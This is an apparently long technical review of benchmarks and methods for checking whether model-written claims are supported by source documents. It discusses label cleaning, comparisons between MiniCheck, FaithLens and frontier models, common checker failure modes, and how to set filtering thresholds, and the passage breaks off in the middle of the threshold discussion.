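Nearly half of the 68 model errors came from overlooking a detail of the claim. A few were errors in arithmetic. One involved a table in which five of the 14 people given a malaria vaccine were infected, as were all six given a placebo. The claim that the infection rates differ by 0.643 is correct, since 1 − 5/14 = 0.643. GPT-4o counted 13 vaccinated people, got 0.615 and rejected the claim. GPT-4o-mini approved this reasoning three times, so the second stage was evidently not very strict.

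Seo and colleagues corrected the 117 labels and moved the 159 ambiguous claims into a separate test set called GrayFacts. The remaining 1,590 claims form another test set, ClearFacts.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

One of the ambiguous claims comes from a football story in AggreFact-CNN, and its verdict depends on whether "Red Devils" and "United" refer to the same club. A model that linked "Red Devils" to Manchester United classified the claim as supported, but an annotator who didn't know the nickname could reasonably have labeled it unsupported. The main difficulty is that the claim requires outside knowledge, but the context is also incomplete, because the reader has to work out that "United" means Manchester United rather than another club with that name.

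Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous claims by their main difficulty:

| Kind | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual: the document is incomplete or indirect | 38% | The claim names the photographer Terry Richardson, and the document only mentions "Richardson" |
| Linguistic: a word or sentence has several readings | 30% | A betting company "apologizes" for a tweet, and its spokesperson's words were "It was a joke, and no offense was meant" |
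| Knowledge: the verdict needs a fact from outside the document | 20% | "Red Devils" and "United" |
| Numerical: the verdict depends on rounding | 10% | The claim gives an average weight of "around 198 pounds", and the document gives 197.9 |

The other 3% fit none of these categories. Some categories seem more ambiguous than others. Probably no one would deny that 197.9 is around 198, but any group of readers could disagree about the betting company's statement. A claim passes Rashkin and colleagues' test if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true "according to this document". Applying that test to the football case requires deciding how much an ordinary reader knows about football.

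Models also disagree more about these claims. Two of the strongest in the study, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the same verdict on 85% of ClearFacts and 69% of GrayFacts.

When Seo and colleagues scored models on GrayFacts against the original labels, o1 got a macro-F1 of 9.4, the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B got 13.5, and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck came first with 30.9. The selection method explains most of this pattern. A claim could enter GrayFacts only if a strong general model had disagreed with its label, so similar models were bound to do far worse than guessing. Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks treat ambiguous cases in slightly different ways, which may also be true.

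The GrayFacts scores mostly reflect how strict each model is. o1 judged about 86% of the claims supported and was nearly always marked wrong, so most of the original labels must be "unsupported". MiniCheck and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which have the two highest scores, each judged only 56% supported.

### What cleaning did to the ranking

The ranking excludes the four models that took part in the search, since the corrections might favour them. That left eight general models and MiniCheck. The general models' prompts contained no solved examples. "R1" marks versions trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model.

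| Model | Macro-F1 before cleaning | Rank | Macro-F1 on ClearFacts | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 6 | 81.2 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 | 7 | 79.5 | 7 |
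| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 8 | 78.1 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 9 | 67.2 | 9 |

Cleaning the data raised every model's score, but MiniCheck gained 7.8 points, compared with 12.7 for o1. MiniCheck dropped from second to fifth, and no other model moved more than one place.

MiniCheck's drop in rank matters less than it appears to. With 1,590 claims, a difference of less than about two points between two models could easily be chance. MiniCheck's original lead over o1 was 0.7 points, so the two were effectively tied, whereas o1 is clearly ahead on ClearFacts. MiniCheck is effectively tied there with the models in fourth and sixth place, and perhaps with the one in third.

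MiniCheck's fifth place also depends on Hover and CoverBench, whose multi-hop claims and tables it handles badly. On the claims from LLM-AggreFact alone, MiniCheck ranks second of the nine both before and after cleaning, though its lead over o1 shrinks from 4.3 points to 1.3. So with the cleaned labels, a small checker can still match a large model on ordinary output, at least when the large model gets no examples.

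The cleaning affected some datasets far more than others. In the sample from AggreFact-CNN, the number of unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21, and in ExpertQA it fell from 50 to 29. Single models have made almost no progress on these two datasets since 2024, and wrong labels now seem to be a good part of the reason. If the AggreFact-CNN test set has a similar problem, many of its 57 unsupported claims aren't clearly unsupported, and a checker loses balanced accuracy by judging them correctly.

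### Labels that nobody reviewed

Seo and colleagues warn against applying the 16% figure to the full benchmarks. Before the search, they had Llama 3.1 405B read each claim without its document and discard any that seemed vague or impossible to verify. This removed about 42% of the claims, and another filter removed 3% that closely copied their documents.

In a separate test on 100 claims from each dataset, the first filter rejected 85 from RAGTruth and 71 from each of the TofuEval sets, but only 6 from REVEAL. One rejected claim was "Employees have 52 days to accept." It is vague by itself, but a reader with the interview transcript would probably know which employees and what offer it refers to. Fact-checking models are often given sentences like this, so the claims in ClearFacts are unusually self-contained. In the unfiltered datasets, the share of ambiguous claims may well be above 9%.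 The share of wrong labels could be higher or lower than in the sample, partly because the sample also has a different balance of supported and unsupported claims.

A more serious problem is that only a general model could trigger a review. Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 claims and 200 wrong labels. General models disagree with 120 of those labels, and people correct them. Nobody reviews the other 80, because the models agree with them. A general model then gains four points from its wrong verdicts on those 80 claims. A narrow checker that gave the right verdict on 50 of them loses 2.5 points.

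MiniCheck's disagreements with the labels could not trigger a review in this study, because it wasn't one of the four models and it gives only a score, with no reasoning for the judges to approve. The human readers also saw the general model's reasoning before deciding, and their instructions encouraged them to ask ChatGPT for help, though not to trust it fully. Leaving the four models out of the ranking removes the most direct advantage, but other general models probably make many of the same mistakes.

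The doubt is about the 1,405 claims that no person reread, not the 117 corrections. Two people accepted each correction, and they rejected the model's reasoning in 68 other cases. Seo and colleagues say preliminary experiments suggested that few of the 1,405 claims were bad, but they don't give a figure.

### A second study that starts with the models

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) relabelled two older sets of news summaries, QAGS-C (235 summaries) and SummEval (1,600), in a similar way. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash read each article and summary, explained their judgement and quoted the first unsupported words they found, if any. The two models and the original label did not all agree in 41 QAGS-C cases and 242 SummEval cases. The researchers reviewed all 41 from QAGS-C and the first 100 from SummEval.

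Two of the researchers made the new judgements independently. They could see the original label and both models' explanations, and they used their own definitions of hallucination. They agreed in 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases, and discussed the rest. If they still disagreed, they used the majority of five votes, one each for the two reviewers, the two models and the original label.

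| Who disputed the original label | Labels overturned in QAGS-C | Labels overturned in SummEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both models | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash only | 6 of 8 | 20 of 27 |
| GPT-5 Mini only | 1 of 12 | 3 of 10 |
| All cases | 22 of 41 | 78 of 100 |

On QAGS-C, the new labels raised Gemini's accuracy from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%, widening Gemini's lead from 1.7 points to 6.0. The accuracy figures for SummEval are estimates because 142 conflicts went unreviewed.

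These results support the view that many benchmark labels are wrong, but the study's design adds to the worry about model-led relabelling. The reviewers saw the models' arguments before they decided. In a deadlock, a label needed only one reviewer's vote if both models supported it. The researchers also never reread the summaries where both models had agreed with the original label, so they could find a wrong label only if at least one model had disagreed with it.

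The reviewers agreed with the models more often when the models reported an error than when they found none. When both models pointed to unsupported words in a summary that the original annotators had passed, the reviewers agreed in 43 of 44 cases. When both models cleared a summary that the annotators had failed, the reviewers agreed in 27 of 40. The original annotators may have missed many of the errors, since it is much easier to confirm an error that someone has pointed out than to find it. However, Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the models' explanations may have influenced the reviewers' decisions.

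The two studies also moved the labels in opposite directions. Most of the labels that Atasoy and colleagues changed went from supported to unsupported, while Seo and colleagues changed more from unsupported to supported, including many on news summaries. The instructions to the models probably contributed to this difference. The prompt in the earlier study allowed a claim to pass if the document strongly implied it, while the prompt in the later one defined a hallucination as anything the article doesn't support and asked for the exact words. Each set of corrected labels may therefore reflect the prompt's standard as well as the annotators' mistakes.

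A fairer test would have people label a random sample of claims, including claims that no model had disputed, without seeing any model's output, but neither study did this.

### What nine examples do for a general model

Most comparisons between narrow checkers and general models use zero-shot prompting, which gives the general model an instruction but no solved examples. Seo and colleagues also tried few-shot prompting, with three solved examples for each of three verdicts (supported, unsupported and contradicted). They took the claims in these examples from ANLI and their own multi-hop data, and edited reasoning that large models had drafted.

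The examples improved 11 of the 12 general models on ClearFacts. (The paper also gives the count as 12 of 13, but the thirteenth model is MiniCheck, which received no examples.) The best result was 88.7 for o1, up from 85.4 without examples and well above MiniCheck's 81.2. The choice of examples made little difference. GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets of nine examples, compared with 83.3 without any.

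Fine-tuning still won easily among models of similar size. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 67.2 to about 74 with examples, seven points below MiniCheck.

The examples may not account for all of the improvement, because the few-shot prompt also included stricter instructions to reject a claim if any of its information was missing from the document. On GrayFacts, the share of claims o1 accepted fell from 86% to 60%, close to MiniCheck's 56%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to be the only model that didn't improve. It was already as strict as MiniCheck, and its acceptance rate fell to 39%. This suggests that much of the gain came from correcting models that had been too lenient. The study doesn't test this by using strict instructions without examples.

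Either way, adding the examples takes a developer almost no effort, and earlier comparisons left them out. They also help without the disputed relabelling. On the uncleaned LLM-AggreFact claims, o1 scored 77.3 with the plain prompt and 84.6 with the examples, while MiniCheck scored 81.6. By early 2025, a frontier model with a good prompt therefore outscored the best-known small checker, though o1 was an extremely expensive way to check a claim.

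### FaithLens and GPT-5.2

FaithLens, the 8-billion-parameter checker that writes explanations, is the strongest published case for a small model since then. Si and colleagues tested it in late 2025 on about 1,200 claims from LLM-AggreFact and Hover, taken from the cleaned collection. FaithLens averaged a macro-F1 of 86.4, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2, 84.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking and 80.7 for MiniCheck.

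The paper presents this as a win over GPT-5.2, but it is a tie. For a checker that is right about 86% of the time, the standard error on 1,200 claims is

√(0.86 × 0.14 / 1,200) ≈ 0.010, or one percentage point.

The standard error of the difference between two models' scores depends on how often the models disagree. If they give different verdicts on 15% of the claims, as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on ClearFacts, it is about 1.1 points, so a lead must be over two points to be unlikely to be due to chance. A lead of 0.3 points is far too small. FaithLens's lead over DeepSeek is borderline, and its lead over MiniCheck is clear.

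The scores for each dataset also look like a tie. GPT-5.2 scored higher on seven of the 12, FaithLens scored higher on four, and they had the same score on Hover. FaithLens has a slightly higher average because of its large leads on AggreFact-XSum and the TofuEval meeting summaries.

A tie with GPT-5.2 is still impressive for a model this small and cheap, but the large models were apparently given no solved examples in their prompts. Si and colleagues copied the scores of several older models from the study by Seo and colleagues, and those scores match that study's zero-shot results. They then ran newer models, including GPT-5.2, under the same settings.

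The table compares average scores on the 11 LLM-AggreFact datasets. The first column shows the average of the results that Si and colleagues list for each dataset. The other columns come from the detailed results of Seo and colleagues, who may have averaged slightly differently.

| Model | Si and colleagues | Seo and colleagues, before cleaning | Before cleaning, with examples | After cleaning | After cleaning, with examples |
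| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 76.3 | 76.8 | 83.3 | 85.0 | 89.5 |
| o1 | 76.5 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 90.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 | 88.1 | 86.2 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion) | 81.2 | 81.6 | – | 86.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4 | – | – | – | – |
| FaithLens | 86.8 | – | – | – | – |

Si and colleagues describe their test data as the cleaned version, but their scores for the first four models are within a point of the scores from before cleaning. They most likely used an early release in which many labels were still uncorrected. Their own runs of GPT-4o, o1 and MiniCheck on rewritten claims also suggest this, because the results were almost identical to the copied ones. FaithLens and GPT-5.2 were therefore probably scored against the same labels.

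If so, the comparison between FaithLens and GPT-5.2 is fair within its limits, but it used labels that seem to penalise general models. Cleaning the labels raised the scores of GPT-4o and o1 by about eight points and MiniCheck's by five. Nobody has published the corresponding change for FaithLens or GPT-5.2. Examples might also help GPT-5.2, though perhaps not by the seven points that o1 gained, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from a higher score and gained nothing. An improvement of two or three points from either source would put GPT-5.2 ahead, but FaithLens might gain as much from corrected labels as GPT-5.2 would, so the published scores don't show which model is better.

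### Models released in 2026

Comparisons in research papers are often out of date by the time they appear. The comparison Bai and colleagues published in January 2026 included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then almost a year old. The version of GPT-5.2 that tied with FaithLens dates from December 2025, and OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models.

The few tests from 2026 are hard to use. Hobbs and Hinson tested one of their system's three models by itself on 2,992 claims from LLM-AggreFact, but they describe it only as a general-purpose frontier model from a commercial provider. With a single instruction, it had a balanced accuracy of 79.6. Their full system scored 80.0 on the same claims, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scores 77.4 on the whole test set. The frontier model therefore leads by about two points, but its score alone has a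 margin of error of about a point and a half either way.

That lead is small for a model that presumably costs far more to run. But the test used the original labels, and wrong labels shrink the differences between scores. If cleaning the labels helps today's general models as much as it helped GPT-4o and o1, the true gap is wider.

The frontier model also made different mistakes from the system's two cheaper decision models. It caught 79.5% of the unsupported claims, while the other two each caught about 67%, but it passed only 79.7% of the supported claims, while they passed about 89%. Its balanced accuracy is only one or two points higher, but a user who mainly wants to catch errors would much prefer it.

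Two other comparisons from 2026 leave out the fine-tuned checkers. One, the test of GPT-6 Astra against Jev, used only 495 claims. The other, as Hobbs and Hinson summarise it, tested RAIM, a system that combines ten open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. On eight benchmarks, RAIM's balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points below that of a frontier model, at a sixty-fourth of the price.

No published test appears to compare MiniCheck or FaithLens with a named 2026 frontier model on corrected labels, with solved examples in the large model's prompt. The best direct evidence comparing small checkers with frontier models therefore covers frontier models about a year older than the ones people now use. A developer choosing between them would learn more by testing both on a few hundred of their own claims, labelled by people who haven't seen either model's verdict.

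## How checkers fail on real text

Teams that test a checker on their own claims need to know what kinds of mistakes to look for. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five checkers: three versions of MiniCheck (7-billion-parameter, Flan-T5 and RoBERTa) and two prompted judges (GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo). It used the development claims from LLM-AggreFact's 11 datasets and split RAGTruth into its four sources, which gave 14 test sets. It then compared the checkers' verdicts claim by claim and grouped the claims by the system that wrote them, two comparisons that a leaderboard average hides.

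### Equal scores, different errors

The average scores of the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck and GPT-4 Turbo differ by about a point, but the two models often flag different claims. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap by dividing the number of claims that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged. If two checkers flag 30 claims each and have 20 in common, the overlap is 20/40, or 50%. The actual overlap was below 50% on five of the 14 sets and below 65% on nine.

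On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo passed 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck passed 53% and caught 67%. Their balanced accuracies were similar, at 60.8 and 60.0, but a developer who reads the flagged claims to learn what a system gets wrong could reach different conclusions depending on the checker.

Users should measure a checker's catch rate and false-alarm rate again on a random labelled sample of each new kind of text. For both MiniCheck and GPT-4 Turbo, the share of supported claims passed and the share of unsupported claims caught differed by more than 20 percentage points on seven of the 14 datasets.

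### Misjudging whole systems

Developers also use checkers to estimate how often a system hallucinates, by measuring the share of its claims that the checker flags. In one part of RAGTruth, six models describe businesses using data from Yelp. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck has a balanced accuracy of 81.6 on these claims, above its average. The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that people labelled unsupported and the percentage that each of three checkers flagged.

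| Model that wrote the claims | Human labels | MiniCheck (7 billion) | MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | GPT-4 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.7 | 7.0 | 37.1 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4 | 3.5 | 9.9 | 57.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 19.5 | 50.8 | 67.7 | 28.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.7 | 29.7 | 56.8 | 24.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 24.5 | 46.7 | 66.5 | 29.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 26.7 | 46.7 | 68.9 | 31.9 |

According to the human labels, Llama 2 70B is slightly more accurate than Mistral 7B. But the larger MiniCheck flags 51% of Llama's claims and 30% of Mistral's, which makes Llama look much worse.

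This can happen because the flagged share depends on three quantities:

flagged share = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Over all the Yelp claims, MiniCheck catches 82% of the unsupported ones and wrongly flags 19% of the supported ones. If those rates applied equally to every model, MiniCheck would flag about 32% of Llama 2 70B's claims and 33% of Mistral's, which would put the two models in the right order. But it flags 50.8% of Llama's claims, and only 19.5% are unsupported, so at least 31.3 of those 50.8 percentage points must be false alarms. MiniCheck therefore wrongly flags at least 39% of Llama's supported claims, compared with about 15% of Mistral's if it catches the usual 82% of Mistral's unsupported claims. Something about how Llama writes evidently causes the extra false alarms, and the overall accuracy doesn't show this because it pools all six models.

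Godbole and Jia also tested pairs of systems for statistically significant differences, first with the human labels and then with each checker's verdicts. On the eight sets with at least six systems, the two results conflicted for about 20% of pairs with the larger MiniCheck and 26% with GPT-4 Turbo. In nearly all the conflicts, the difference was significant in only one of the two tests. Godbole and Jia report that no checker reversed the direction of a significant difference, but their detailed results include one reversal, by the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck.

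Checkers' errors grow when one unsupported claim fails a whole answer. On the interview summaries in TofuEval, GPT-4 Turbo and the RoBERTa MiniCheck have nearly the same balanced accuracy. But for one summariser, people found errors in 49% of the summaries, while GPT-4 Turbo flagged 19% and MiniCheck flagged 79%.

A comparison of systems should therefore include labeled claims from each one. If that is too expensive, labels for one system can help correct the estimates for others. Godbole and Jia set the larger MiniCheck's threshold so that the share of claims it flagged for one system matched that system's labeled hallucination rate, then used the same threshold for the other five. On the Yelp data, the average error in the estimated hallucination rate fell from 15.4 points to 6.0. The best threshold for judging single claims can still give poor estimates of the overall rate. Choosing the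 threshold with the best balanced accuracy raised the error to 19.3 points.

Solving the formula for e gives (flagged share − f) / (c − f). This requires a good estimate of c, but a system that rarely hallucinates produces too few unsupported claims to estimate c well. When Godbole and Jia measured the rates on GPT-3.5 Turbo's Yelp descriptions and used them to correct the estimates for the other systems, the corrected estimates were wrong by 53 points on average.

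All of this assumes that the human labels are right, which is doubtful for ExpertQA in particular.

### Word overlap and small edits

Checkers tend to accept claims that reuse the document's wording, which may be one reason their error rates vary by writer. Godbole and Jia measured overlap as the share of a claim's pairs of adjacent words that also appear in the document. If the document reads "the Knicks beat the Rockets", the false claim "the Knicks beat the Bucks" shares three of its four pairs, while the true claim "the Rockets lost to the Knicks" shares only two of its five.

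In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most words with the source. They also wrongly flagged supported claims more often when those claims shared few words with the source, which penalises a system for using its own words. Word overlap may not be the only cause, because a claim in new words often also requires more inference.

Rewriting a claim without changing its meaning is a more direct test. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) used GPT-4o to make seven kinds of edits to 711 summaries of science fiction stories, European Court of Human Rights judgments and computer science papers. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck's scores barely changed after most of the edits. Its average for the legal summaries was 0.84 before editing and 0.83 to 0.85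 after they were paraphrased, simplified, shortened or reworded with different vocabulary. AlignScore's average fell from 0.52 to 0.38 after paraphrasing. MiniCheck was less steady on the stories, where its scores for individual summaries changed more than those of most other methods.

Negation had a much larger effect. When GPT-4o rewrote the legal summaries with negations meant to be logically equivalent, MiniCheck's average fell to 0.40. But many of these rewrites were wrong. For example, one summary says that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluids, and the rewrite says they do not. An entailment model classified 54% to 68% of the negated sentences, depending on the dataset, as contradicting the original summaries, compared with about 5% or less for the other edits. Mujahid and colleagues argue that some of these sentences only look contradictory out of context. Even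 so, much of the drop probably came from MiniCheck correctly rejecting false statements.

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) gives better evidence of a problem with negation, from tests of the Flan-T5 MiniCheck. In one example, a summary says that someone "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day, and a rewritten version says that the person did not realise the test was not on that day. The meaning is the same, but such changes often lowered the score.

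Ramprasad and Wallace also found that, for most of the methods they tested, adding an accurate but unrelated sentence from the source to a faulty summary raised its score at least as much as fixing the error did. Even adding text with no factual content could raise a summary's score by 0.10 to 0.15 on specialised checkers, including MiniCheck.

A user can test for these shortcuts with about 50 supported claims that the checker accepts. Rewording each claim should leave the verdict unchanged, and changing one name, date or number should reverse it. Both tests are necessary because a checker that accepts everything would pass the rewording test.

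Prompted judges can also rely on facts learned in training instead of on the document. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini encyclopaedia articles along with supported and unsupported claims. It scored the unsupported claim higher in 0.2% of cases, and in 3.1% when the articles had been altered to contradict well-known facts. They didn't run this test on MiniCheck, but a user can, by changing a well-known fact in a document and checking whether the verdict matches the altered text.

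### Evidence far apart in the source

Cutting a long document into chunks can split the evidence for a claim across them. Godbole and Jia measured this effect by giving the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, which can process 32,000 tokens at once, the same short chunks as the original models. On documents of more than 500 words, the share of claims it labeled as supported fell by about 6 points.

The effect was largest on WiCE. The share of supported claims that the model passed fell from 84% to 63%, while the share of unsupported claims it caught rose only from 87% to 91%. Balanced accuracy on these documents dropped from 85.5 to 76.9.

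Word overlap can help predict which claims chunking will make harder to verify. If a claim shares more word pairs with the whole document than with any single chunk, its evidence may be spread across chunks. On eight of the 11 datasets in this analysis, chunking changed the verdict from supported to unsupported for more than 10% of such claims. The opposite change always affected fewer than 5%.

Giving the checker only the most relevant sentences can be worse than chunking. In tests by Mujahid and colleagues, the larger MiniCheck gave the legal summaries an average score of 0.84 when it was given whole judgments, 0.47 with single retrieved sentences, and 0.60 with two neighbouring sentences added on each side. For the stories, the corresponding scores were 0.56, 0.11 and 0.19. People wrote the summaries, so most of these low scores are probably false alarms, though there were no human labels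 to confirm this.

To test for this problem, a user can collect rejected claims whose evidence comes from two distant passages and check them again against just those two passages, placed side by side. If many verdicts change, the checker can judge the claims but has trouble finding or connecting the evidence.

### Summaries chosen because checkers disagree

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) built *FaithBench*, a benchmark made entirely from difficult cases. They ran five detectors on summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, from eight families. A passage qualified if the detectors disagreed about at least seven of its ten summaries. After the team removed messy passages, 11 annotators marked the doubtful words in the remaining 750 summaries of 75 passages.

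RAGAS, a tool that splits a summary into claims and here used GPT-4o to judge them, had the best balanced accuracy, at 62.3%. GPT-4o scored 56.2% when it judged whole summaries with a simple prompt. The three original MiniCheck models scored between 50.1% and 55.2%, little better than guessing. They also judged whole summaries, although they were designed to check sentences.

These scores are low because FaithBench favors cases on which checkers disagree. Suppose two checkers each judge 90 of 100 claims correctly, and four of their mistakes are on the same claims. Each is then wrong alone on six others, so they disagree on 12 claims. Each checker is right on only six of those 12, although both are 90% accurate overall. FaithBench used five detectors and a looser rule, but the effect is similar. Its scores measure performance on contested cases and don't show how often a checker fails on typical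 summaries.

Bao and colleagues also added two labels for borderline cases. "Questionable" means that people could reasonably disagree about whether something is a hallucination. "Benign" means a clear hallucination that is supported by common knowledge or reasoning and that a reader would probably accept. The remaining hallucinations are "unwanted". The correct election year in the Goldsmith summary would probably count as benign. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added the most benign material, which was the worst problem in 21% of its summaries.

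Even specialists found these distinctions hard. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators reached 0.75 on summaries that were either clean or clearly bad. Agreement fell to 0.68 when "benign" was a third category, and to 0.58 when the third category was "questionable" and benign cases counted as clean. The annotators reached these scores after discussing their disagreements. Before that, agreement was sometimes as low as zero.

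Bao and colleagues score questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as acceptable, so a checker that follows the strict definition of support is marked wrong for flagging true information that the source doesn't contain. For nine of 13 detectors, over 70% of the errors were unwanted hallucinations they missed. For the DeBERTa MiniCheck the figure was 42%, and a larger share of its errors came from flagging acceptable summaries.

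A team can build a similar set by running two or three checkers on its own text and labelling the claims they disagree on. This finds informative mistakes quickly, but it misses errors that all the checkers share, and it can't be used to estimate error rates.

### Specialist documents

In finance, the larger MiniCheck mostly fails by rejecting supported claims. Sharma and colleagues tested it on three sets of financial claims, where its accuracy was 72%, 69% and 59%. It passed only 58%, 46% and 39% of the supported claims. Going by the published precision figures, it caught 85% to 93% of the unsupported ones. A bank that used it as a filter would catch most unsupported statements but discard about half of the supported ones.

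Training on synthetic financial examples left much of this problem unsolved. The share of supported claims that passed rose to only 58% on the second set and 47% on the third. Since most of the mistakes are rejections of supported claims, lowering the threshold might also help, and it takes much less work than retraining.

In medicine, combining two kinds of checker may be safer than using one. In *FActBench*, Afzal, Vladika and Matthes (2025) checked medical text from six language models with an entailment model and with a prompted judge that wrote out its reasoning. The scores agreed best with those of medical experts when both methods had to reach the same verdict. But if a text must pass both checks, more correct statements will fail.

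A specialist should label the test claims in such fields. The sample should include plenty of correct paraphrases as well as errors, because MiniCheck would have looked excellent on the financial claims if the test had contained only errors.

### Other languages

MiniCheck's training examples are all in English, and good results in English may not carry over to other languages. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) gave two small general models claims paired with correct evidence. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 80% of the English claims, 71% of the German, 25% of the Greek and 18% of the Romanian. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 58%, 64%, 47% and 34%. Nearly all the claims were false, so these figures mainly measure how often each model answered "refuted". Llama evidently rejected far fewer false claims in Greek and Romanian, but it may have handled true ones better.

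A small model trained for the task can do much better than larger general ones. In *When Scale Meets Diversity* (2025), Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues compared models on X-Fact, which has about 31,000 claims in 25 languages from fact-checking websites. XLM-R, an encoder with 270 million parameters, had a macro-F1 of 57.7, while the best of three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters scored 16.9. XLM-R scored 43.2 in languages missing from the training data.

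The large models' scores are so low partly because of the task. X-Fact has seven labels, from "true" to "complicated", and macro-F1 gives each of them equal weight. About 39% of the training claims are labelled "false". If the test claims are similar, a model that always answered "false" would be right about 39% of the time and get a macro-F1 of about 8. With evidence, the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 was right 39.5% of the time and got a macro-F1 of 15.9. It did best on the common labels and mostly missed the rare ones.

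The large models also made poor use of the evidence. Qwen's best result, 16.9, came from fine-tuning on the claims alone. Shcharbakova and colleagues suggest that XLM-R has an advantage because it can compare every word of the claim with every word of the evidence in both directions, while the larger models process text from left to right. XLM-R was also pretrained on 100 languages, while the others officially support between 8 and 29.

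The training methods also differed. XLM-R had all its parameters trained, while the large models got only solved examples or LoRA adapters. This can't explain most of the gap, because XLM-R scored 51.4 with only its classification head trained. The scoring program may also have misread some of the large models' answers because of their format, which Shcharbakova and colleagues left for later analysis. Their result is good evidence for training a small multilingual model when labels are available, but weaker evidence about grounded checking, because the labels rate whether a claim is true, not whether a given document supports it.

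Translating non-English text into English before checking it doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025), translation raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B by 4.1 points for Hindi but lowered it by 5.2 points for French. Synthetic training data may work better. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) generated such data for 215 languages and used it to train classifiers for 30 European languages.

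A user can quickly test a checker in another language by translating labelled English claims and their documents, then running the checker on both versions. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) defines a suitable measure of consistency, the share of claims judged correctly in English that the model also judges correctly in the other language. If a checker gets 80 claims right in English and 60 of those right in Danish, its consistency is 75%. A fluent reader should review the translations first, because a mistranslated claim's original label may no longer be correct. Human-labelled text originally written in the target language is better where it exists, and *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) provides some for Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish.

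## Putting a checker to work: filters, leaderboards and training rewards

Developers use checkers to filter unsupported sentences out of a model's answers, to rank language models by how often they hallucinate, and to train models to hallucinate less. A checker that is useful for one of these jobs can be misleading or harmful in another, because the effect of its mistakes depends on how common hallucinations are in the text it checks and on how developers use its verdicts.

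### Filtering when errors are rare

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 sentences, of which 50 are unsupported. A checker with a catch rate of 75% flags about 38 of those 50. If its false-alarm rate is 25%, it also flags about 238 of the 950 supported sentences. Only 14% of the roughly 275 flagged sentences are unsupported.

This checker's balanced accuracy is 75%, close to what good checkers score on LLM-AggreFact. Most of its flags are still wrong because there are 19 supported sentences for every unsupported one.

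Lowering the threshold makes the checker flag fewer sentences. The table is based on the assumption that this cuts the catch rate to 50% and the false-alarm rate to 5%.

| Setting | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 0 | 50 | 0 | – |
| Low threshold | 25 | 25 | 47.5 | 34% |
| High threshold | 37.5 | 12.5 | 237.5 | 14% |
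| Flag everything | 50 | 0 | 950 | 5% |

The low threshold has a slightly worse balanced accuracy, 72.5%, but many users would prefer it. Moving from the low threshold to the high one catches 12.5 more errors but adds 190 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Having no filter is better if a missed error is less than about twice as bad as a false alarm, and having someone read every sentence is better if it is more than 57 times as bad.

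Suppose a false alarm wastes one minute of an editor's time and a published error takes 30 minutes to correct. False alarms and published errors then take up about 610 minutes with the high threshold, 800 with the low one, 950 if the editor reads everything and 1,500 with no filter. The high threshold wastes the least time, even though six out of seven of its flags are wrong.

The calculation changes if software acts on the flags automatically. At the high threshold, a program that deletes flagged sentences would remove 238 good ones along with 38 bad ones. Blocking every answer that contains a flagged sentence is worse. If the checker's mistakes are independent, a ten-sentence answer with no errors would get through 60% of the time at the low threshold and only 6% at the high one.

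### Setting the threshold

If a checker's score p were the true probability that a claim is supported, the best threshold would follow directly from the costs. Let M be the cost of a missed error and F the cost of a false alarm. Passing the claim costs (1 − p)M on average, and flagging it costs pF, so the user should flag it when

p < M / (M + F)

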